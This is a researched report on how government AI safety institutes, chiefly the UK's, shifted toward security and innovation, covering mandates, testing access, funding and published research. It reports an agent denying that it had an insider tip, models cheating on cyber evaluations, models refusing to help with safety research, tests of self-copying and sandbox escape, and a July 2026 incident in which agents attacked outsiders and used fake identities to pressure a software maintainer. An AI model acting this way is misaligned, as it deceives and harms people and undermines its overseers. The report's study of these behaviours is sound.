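# How government AI safety institutes shifted toward security and innovation

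## What the AI safety institutes were set up to do, and how drift can be judged

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in early November 2023, and other governments followed. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. The new names all drop the word "safety", which invites the charge of mission drift, meaning a lasting move of a body's actual work away from its founding purpose. Judging that charge requires knowing what the founders wanted.

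### Two institutes in one week

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the country's Vaccine Taskforce, gave it an initial £100 million and had its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science and technology department had one AI researcher, he recalled in UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

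At the time, AI companies did most of the testing of their own models, and no outsider could verify the results. The UK Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued in its first progress report for a neutral third party, since the companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". A university or nonprofit could in principle fill that role. But in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers argued for a government body, largely on the grounds that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use.

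The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, the UK government document *AI Safety Summit* (2023) had narrowed the agenda to two kinds of risk from frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day. Officials left bias, discrimination and mass automation to other forums. The first risk, misuse, is harm that people do with the help of AI, such as a biological or cyber attack. To assess it, a tester asks what a person could do with the model that they could not do with a search engine. The second, loss of control, means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. This can happen without anyone intending harm, so the tester looks at whether the system can deceive its operators, copy itself or work around attempts to stop it.

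In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Catastrophic risk here means the risk that misuse of AI, or AI systems acting on their own, could cause mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments discussed testing with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Accounts of what the companies promised differ. According to the chair's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. The government told the UK Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. By February 2024, Hogarth wrote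 in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing before and after release. The later accounts used firmer wording, but the obligation had not changed, and the chair's statement set no deadline or penalty.

The UK turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that same day, with the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called unlikely but extreme. This gave the institute a wider remit than the summit that launched it. Ministers also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, if the need persisted. Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank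 CSIS put this at about £50 million a year in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview with the first US director. Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 in May.

The American institute came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in the week of the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) says the institute would "lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. The department also gave it considerable work on standards, including those for authenticating AI-generated content, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

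Congress provided $10 million for fiscal year 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That was less than a sixth of Allen's figure for the UK, and it had to cover new testing experts, a joint research centre and a consortium of outside organisations that soon had 280 members. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* lists the first leaders as Elizabeth Kelly, director, and Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training language models on human feedback, became head of safety.

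Leading American companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, went further in August 2024 by signing memoranda with the US institute (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

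### What happens when an institute tests a model

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testers design their experiments and draft the report before the company gives them access to the model, because a release may be imminent. The testers want a "helpful-only" version, meaning one without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. They also want to switch off other safeguards and train the model further on tasks of their own. They want this access because a public version that refuses to discuss pathogens would reveal little about what it could explain to somebody who had broken the safeguards.

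Capability tests begin with automated question sets, and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results look worrying, specialists spend another week or two testing the model by hand. A large jump in capability can justify several weeks of expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model, and of trials comparing people using AI with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. To test agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, the testers often hide a "flag" in a target computer and see whether the agent can find it. In safeguard tests, they attack the model's protections directly. The institute reports its findings to the developer, if possible before release and in time for fixes, and uses them to inform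 the government. It described this sequence as an ideal it had not yet reached.

UK AISI's early results varied in quality. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and that basic prompting broke one model's safeguards immediately. The evidence on loss of control was more illustrative. Apollo Research, an outside partner, built a simulated trading firm, gave an AI agent an illegal insider tip and put it under pressure to perform. The agent bought the stock 70% of the time and often denied having had the tip when its manager asked. UK AISI cautioned that a single staged example supports no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in real use.

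Testers depend on the company for much of what they need. In 2023 the UK government could say only that it would seek access for its institute. The American arrangements are no firmer. The Next Web reported in 2026 that companies can withdraw at any time, that no statute requires testing before release, and that the US centre cannot delay or block a release. A company therefore breaks no rule if it declines testing, hands over a model days before launch, or withholds the version without safeguards. Because evaluators rely on companies' cooperation, they also have some reason to keep their published criticism mild.

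Defenders of voluntary access think companies have an incentive to cooperate. Kelly told CSIS that companies were eager to do so because an accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. She said her institute had no regulatory power because it needed to stay nimble. In August 2026, after agents had crossed boundaries during cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

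### Measuring, warning and making someone act

Governing a catastrophic risk takes three things. Someone has to measure the risk, for instance by testing whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. Someone has to warn the people who can reduce it, early enough for them to act. And someone needs the power to make a developer fix, delay or withdraw the model.

The founders set up the institutes to test AI systems and warn of risks, but explicitly gave them no power to make anyone act. In the UK document, the tests were to serve as an "early warning system", and the institute's core functions included testing, research and sharing information with governments, companies and the public. The UK institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. Kelly described her own institute's guidance on misuse, which had seven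 objectives and 21 recommended practices, as best practice, never as a requirement.

Biden's order contained one compulsory measure aimed at frontier developers. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly ten times the figure for most models then on the market, had to report its existence and their own safety testing to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department from the safety institute, was responsible for the requirement and had not finished writing the rules by July 2024. The measure required only reporting, so a company could comply and still release a dangerous model.

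An institute that does not regulate is therefore working as its founders designed it to, and has not drifted. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that NIST wanted its testing partnerships to produce "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of the models. Kelly could have described the aim in much the same words two years earlier.

The founders never meant measurement to stand alone. The UK government expected the institute's research to inform regulation and wanted companies to respond to its findings, and the institute's own staff began work on capability thresholds that "should trigger certain actions". The fault lies with governments, which did not tie those thresholds to required action. Allen suggested a substitute for legal force, and Kelly agreed with him. A bank's chief technology officer could read the institute's guidance and ask an AI supplier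 to show that it complied. That may work for faults that hurt the bank. It looks much weaker for catastrophic risk, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be parties to the contract, and the bank has little reason to pay for their protection.

### Telling drift from other changes

Drift has to be judged by what a body does, so the same five questions apply to each case: what is its mandate, what does it work on, what access does it have, what does it publish, and who must act on its findings?

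The mandate is the easiest of these to look up and probably the least informative. Before it was renamed, the UK institute was already describing its mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". By June 2026, the mission on its official page, UK AISI's *AI Security Institute*, was to equip them with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Almost any testing programme would fit either description. Talk of innovation is also little evidence of drift, because the founders used it freely. Kelly called safe innovation the goal of the whole Commerce Department, and UK ministers hoped that safer AI would speed adoption.

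How staff spend their time is better evidence. One baseline is the UK testing agenda of February 2024, which covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, and safeguards. Companies can reduce the institutes' access without announcing it, by providing it later or providing less. UK AISI kept its methods confidential from the outset to prevent manipulation of the tests, and planned to publish only selected results, so later secrecy is a change only if it goes further. Nobody was legally required to act when the institutes were founded, so any legal duty since then would be a gain.

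Four kinds of change are easy to mistake for one another.

A body may change its name without changing anything else. The UK body had already been renamed once before it became an institute. In September 2023 the government told Parliament that the Foundation Model Taskforce was now the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect the role it already had, and Hogarth remained its chair.

Whether a narrower remit amounts to drift depends on which subjects it drops. When the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), announced the institute's new name, he maintained in *AI Security Institute* that its work did not centre on bias and that its priorities had always been the same. But a year earlier its researchers had published a test for bias, in which a language model recommended diplomacy as a career to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time and to one with less affluent parents 13% of the time. Bias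 did leave the remit, but the Bletchley summit had set it aside from the start, and Kyle kept the risks that come "from the models themselves".

An institute that loses capacity keeps its instructions but lacks the means to carry them out. In the year the US institute received its first $10 million, NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent and its maintenance backlog grew, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Such a shortage becomes drift only if managers respond by dropping the work on severe risks and keeping the rest.

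Loss of independence is the hardest form of drift to see from outside. It happens when the companies being tested, or politicians with a stake in the result, gain a say over what the testers examine or report. One warning sign is secrecy. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* discusses a White House framework that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, may read. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether those companies wrote the terms. A testing body working under such secrecy could keep its name, remit and whole budget while its findings lost most of their value as a warning.

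## The UK institute's change of name in February 2025

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. In Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Axios (2025) reported the new name the day before Kyle's announcement and quoted a statement in which he called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress".

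Kyle could make the change in a speech because ministers had created the institute without legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. Four documents explain what he wanted. The press release came first, and newspapers were reporting it just after midnight. He gave the speech later that day. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee.

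### The old mandate and the new one

The February 2025 documents compare as follows with the UK government's November 2023 list of subjects for testing.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Kept, and first in every document |
| Cyber-attacks | Listed | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only "cyber-criminality" | Added, with a new team |
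| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Ruled out |
| Manipulation, privacy, psychological harm | Listed | No mention |
| Safeguards | Listed | In the speech only |
| Loss of control | Listed | In the speech, statement and letter, but not the press release |

The clearest loss is the institute's work on bias. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) repeated this in his letter to Onwurah and pointed to other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. Supporting remedies is different from measuring bias in the newest models, so the letter does not establish that anyone took over the testing.

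The institute's earlier hiring, like its published test for bias, is evidence against the claim in Kyle's written statement that its priorities had always been the same. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts, which suggests that this work was then a priority. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on such topics.

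Freedom of speech is a stranger item, because the founders never listed it, though they did list disinformation and persuasion, the nearest subjects. Kyle told his Munich audience that the institute's staff "are not politicians", probably in response to a suspicion that government testers would police what chatbots may say. He did not say whether the staff could continue to study manipulation or psychological harm.

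The link with defence was not entirely new, since the founders had already planned to draw on defence and national security specialists. Kyle now named a partner, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, Dstl, which would help assess what frontier models can do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses. The criminal misuse team, which the institute would run with the Home Office, was new, and its subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

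In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Anyone can download an open model, so the institute can test it without asking the developer. But he added that "we can't discuss these results publicly" and that Britain would share them with allies. The institute's founders had promised to make its work available to the world, though they meant to publish only selected test results. If Kyle meant all results, outsiders stood to lose more from this restriction than from the new name, because Parliament, customers and independent researchers can't act on a warning that only allied governments receive. His wording is unclear, and he may have meant only some of the results.

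On who must act, nothing moved. Kyle assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

### Growth and the agreement with Anthropic

The press release put security and growth in its title. Kyle linked the two by arguing that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so finding and reducing the risks speeds adoption. The founders had argued much the same in 2023. The new element was an agreement with a commercial partner, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The department's new Sovereign AI unit had arranged the agreement, and the government announced it in the same press release.

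Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dated 13 February. The government and Anthropic would explore how AI could improve citizens' access to government information and services. They would also look at scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use Claude at work. Through the institute, the department and Anthropic would continue their research on the "capabilities and security risks" of AI systems, to "enable the significant AI opportunities".

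Critics had good reason to read the two announcements together. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* noted that the institute had tested Claude before release only a few months earlier. The same department and minister were therefore responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and trying to attract the company as a supplier and investor in British growth. Coulter (2025), in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*, placed the deal in the context of the Labour government's retreat from calls to regulate AI since it took office in 2024. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted the refusal to sign in Paris, the new name and the memorandum as signs of a single policy that safety must not delay growth.

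The memorandum only partly supports them. It is voluntary and not legally binding, leaves later procurement decisions open, and gives Anthropic no say over what the institute tests or reports. But it also has no rule separating the testers from the officials seeking Anthropic's help. This omission mattered more as the relationship grew. Anthropic later announced that the department had selected it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, giving the government such agreements with two of the companies whose models its institute examines. When ministers scrapped the technology department in July 2026, they moved both AI policy and dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts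 AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

This conflict of interest is a reason to check the institute's findings on Claude carefully, but it is not evidence that anyone softened them.

### Supporters and critics

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle's statement cannot be literally true, because in the same press release the government dropped one subject and created a team for another. A weaker claim, that the tests for severe risks would continue, is consistent with everything he and his officials published.

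Much of the press reported something close to the opposite. TechRadar ran the headline *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Computing reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech. Meyer was more careful, writing in Fortune that the institute still explored some security risks but "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a fair inference from the press release, which did not mention loss of control, but Kyle's speech later the same day contradicted it.

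A few sources described the change as an expansion, which holds if one counts only the additions to the institute's remit. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a "broadened role" that added fraud and child sexual abuse to the more existential risks. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) also describes a broader mandate, covering both safety and security, although it gives the wrong month for the renaming.

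The loudest British complaints were about bias. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a statement by Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" and national security an essential duty of government. But he objected that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed to be understood, and that nobody had said who would now do that work. He also told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and cited scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Birtwistle was right about the founding remit, and the loss he described was real, but we can infer little from it about catastrophic risk, which a body can study well without studying bias.

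Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the defence partnership. She saw it as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier models in defence and national security. She argued that these models have security weaknesses and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute might investigate these weaknesses, but feared that superficial checks would give the systems a "clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

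Kyle had described Dstl's role as assessing dangerous scientific capabilities, which is different from approving models for military use, so Khlaaf inferred more than the documents stated. Her demand for insulation does not depend on that inference, because it applies equally to a department that wants Anthropic's help with public services.

People who worry mainly about severe harm had reason to welcome a narrower remit. A small staff can test for more dangerous capabilities if it leaves bias to others, and it may also avoid a partisan dispute. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted the new name on the condition that the work continued. MacKenzie quotes him in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Bhatti criticised the institute's narrow focus in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a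 Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*. Her think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, thought the institute was "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks when it should have become a centre for putting AI to use. Her criticism suggests that she did not think the government had given up on risk.

### Whether "security" includes loss of control

The most important objection concerning catastrophic risk is that a focus on misuse neglects dangers from AI systems themselves. The Center for AI Policy, an American group, made this case in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It argued that "security" usually implies an adversary, and that the harms on the institute's new list all had a clear perpetrator, such as someone who builds a weapon, launches a cyber-attack or commits fraud. It added that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down,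 and that a malfunction in an electricity grid or on a battlefield could be devastating with no criminal involved.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lends the linguistic point some scholarly support, since it also separates the two terms by intent. By that kind of distinction, a system that escapes control without anyone intending harm is a safety problem. But general usage does not settle what Kyle meant. The government's 2023 document had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption. By that definition, a chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen is not a security problem, and the renamed institute would have lost its main subject. Kyle evidently meant national security, which can include any grave threat to the country, whoever or whatever causes it.

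He told the Munich conference that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), "would be catastrophic". He was milder in the written statement and the letter, where he repeated the warning of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come from the models themselves. He added that Britain could not afford to ignore this.

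Other officials have since used the word in the same broad way. In a House of Lords debate in July 2025, Lord Vallance, the science minister, said that AI safety was very important and "that is why we formed the AI Security Institute" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The House of Lords Library quotes an MI5 speech that named the institute among the bodies that should be thinking about AI's potential to do harm, even if it never "means" to.

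Specialists are also broadening the term "security". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts the containment of "potentially malicious AI agents" as part of AI security, which makes the model itself the adversary. This fits the abilities the founders had listed under loss of control, such as deceiving operators. It fits an ordinary malfunction in a power grid much less well, but such faults hardly appeared in the founding list either. The Center for AI Policy was therefore right that the new word fits some dangers badly, but wrong to conclude that ministers had confined the institute to misuse.

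Loss of control became less prominent. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of a model's behaviour can verify, groups the renaming with the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but argues that together they moved public discussion away from checking for catastrophic risk before release. A subject that ministers leave out of their press release is easier to cut later because fewer people will notice.

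Drift is more likely, however, to come from the work Kyle added on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are grave crimes but not catastrophic risks. The government gave no budget, headcount or division of staff time for the new team in any of the four documents. New money for the team would have left the older programmes intact, but if it drew on the same researchers and computers, the institute could do steadily less about catastrophic risk without removing anything from its list. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had kept a focus on catastrophic risk in his own work across the research teams. This is encouraging, but one senior scientist's account of his own time is not enough to judge the institute's projects and staffing.

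## What the UK institute has worked on since the change

The institute's publications are better evidence of drift than ministers' speeches or one scientist's account of his own time. The AI Security Institute listed 97 blog posts between February 2024 and late October 2026, announcing papers, test results, software, grants and partnerships. Seventy-two of them came after Kyle announced the new name.

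### The agenda and the teams

In March 2025, a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute was hiring for a Safeguards Analysis team to counter misuse, and for Control and Alignment teams to counter loss of control. Alignment researchers try to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. Control researchers assume a system may attempt them anyway and look for ways to stop it.

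Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (work with both beneficial and harmful applications, such as biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence. Human influence covers manipulation and persuasion, so the institute kept a subject that Kyle's documents had left out. The list leaves out bias, as Kyle had promised. The staff chose risks mainly for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm or to threaten national security, which is close to what the founders wanted.

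The autonomous systems team asked whether developers could control their models well enough, given what the models can do. It had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to finish a legitimate job while sending out a model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, without a second model noticing. The alignment team wrote in the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025) that no known technical remedy would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence.

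### How the published work divides

The table sorts the 72 later posts by main subject, judged from each title and summary. Posts about breaking or strengthening a model's safeguards count as misuse, and the post on grants for alignment research counts as loss of control.

| Main subject | Posts | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20 | Cyber (9), safeguards and model security (6), crime (3), biology (2) |
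| Loss of control and alignment | 18 | Sabotage, self-copying, escape from test environments, monitoring of agents |
| Societal effects | 8 | Persuasion, elections, work, everyday use of AI |
| Testing methods and tools | 11 | Statistics, software, ways of reading test records |
| The organisation | 15 | Partnerships, annual reviews, the research agenda |

Excluding those on tools and organisational news, 46 posts deal with a particular kind of risk. Misuse accounts for 43% of them, loss of control for 39% and societal effects for 17%. Some of the sorting is debatable. Of the 18 posts on loss of control, three could go in another category, namely those on cheating in tests, on what an agent can learn about its test environment and on the alignment grants. The other 15 would still make up about a third of the 46.

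Most of the 25 earlier posts announce tools, grants, events or partnerships, explain methods, report progress, or describe tests that covered several risks. Because these posts do not focus on one kind of risk, a percentage comparison with 2024 would be misleading. Only one of the 25 summaries mentions loss of control by name, and it describes an August 2024 plan for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. Work on loss of control has therefore become easier to find since the renaming, and the blog does not support the view that ministers confined the institute to misuse.

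Counting blog posts is a crude way to measure the institute's work, because a short notice counts as much as a year-long study and the count doesn't show how many people worked on each. It certainly understates biology, since the institute declined to describe its dual-use science work in the agenda and published both biology posts on the same day in October 2026. It may understate criminal misuse for similar reasons. Still, three posts on crime in 20 months are little evidence that the new criminal misuse team has pushed out the older programmes, which in February 2025 was the most likely way for the institute's focus to drift.

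### Cyber and biological tests

All nine cyber posts date from 2026. The institute tests models partly on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent must work through step by step. In one study, it ran seven language models on two of these ranges. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

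The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, which has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. It also found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Separately, the institute and the US centre found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models. The gap between open and closed models matters because a company's safeguards protect only its own service, and users can remove the protections from a comparable model once it is available for download.

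In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores like these. It had also found that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent may use, which can make a model look less able than it is. Any single score therefore deserves caution, but the institute has found that newer models do better on several kinds of test.

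The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests across its research areas. The *AI Security Institute* page of Kris Yotam's wiki quotes the report's finding that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The laboratory result matters more for catastrophic risk, because theory is of limited use to an attacker who cannot do the practical work.

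In October 2026 the institute studied a possible remedy, in which developers of open models that work with proteins remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The researchers found that this worked and did little damage to the model's other abilities, but that further training might undo it. A companion study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will protect the public less than the tools' developers hope.

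### Alignment, grants and persuasion

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., April 2026) describes a test of whether four frontier models would try to undermine safety research when given the role of coding assistant inside an AI company. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with the research. A company that relied on such models for this work would lose their help even without sabotage. The test covered only one kind of job, and events three months later gave reason not to generalize the sabotage finding to others.

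The institute also funds alignment research by outsiders through the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. That is about two-fifths of the institute's yearly budget, although partners supplied part of the money. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, each project must address one of two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. Raising this much for such work suggests that the institute is still interested in loss of control.

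Some sympathetic observers doubt that grant-making is the best use of the institute. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called its record "highly effective" but warned against overstretching its technical staff, for example by turning it into a research funder. They would rather see it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems. They acknowledged that this would go beyond its present remit and need a political decision. It would also bring the institute closer to the government's growth policy and change its purpose much more than the 2025 shift did.

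Persuasion is the best-known part of the institute's work on societal effects. In September 2025 it reported on a large study of how people use AI to find political information and whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. In December *Science* published its large study of what makes conversational AI persuasive. The Star reported that the institute's research that year found chatbots can swing people's political opinions. This work is also relevant to catastrophic risk, because the institute lists manipulating humans among the abilities that could help an AI system evade control. In July 2026 its staff saw an agent try something similar on a stranger.

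### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. The testers had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. The AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that some of the agents had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations.

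The institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, adds that the attempt included creating fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The institute knew of no harm to outside parties but treated the matter as a serious security incident.

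Mistakes by the institute's own staff contributed to the models' behaviour. Cyber Daily reports that staff had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive methods. The testers also had not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), because they assumed alignment training made such an instruction unnecessary.

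That assumption was surprising, because the institute's alignment team considered no known remedy reliable in the long run. Institute staff had also published two studies that gave reasons to doubt that containment would hold, though neither predicted an attack on an outsider. The first, in March 2026, tested whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run them. The second, in April, described an agent that identified the organisation running it and one of the operators from inside a sandbox on the institute's own research platform.

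A badly configured task can explain why an agent looked for another way to succeed, but not why it deceived a stranger. The institute said the agent's conduct showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and was more severe than it had expected, as Cyber Daily also reports.

In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws wider lessons about how models behave and how people can oversee them. In related research described by The Star, the institute is studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. If they do, a good test result is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

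OpenAI's models have shown the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol took some of the unsanctioned actions in July, and in September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The incident produced some of the institute's most useful evidence on loss of control, but it also exposed a member of the public to an attack that no one had authorised. Testers can protect outsiders by cutting off the internet, but this makes the environment less realistic, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The institute wrote both the first report and the later investigation, so readers depend heavily on it to be candid about its own errors.

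### Budget, staff and leadership

By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It started with roughly £50 million a year, and in May 2024 it had just over 30 technical researchers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated that the institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart.

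The institute has not lost capacity, and it is due to receive more funding. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years of the June budget, although the Treasury did not say how many years the new money would cover.

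The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the institute's own new funding. Accepting this help from two companies the institute tests increases the government's conflict of interest, which began with the Anthropic memorandum, though the credits go to the lab and not to the institute.

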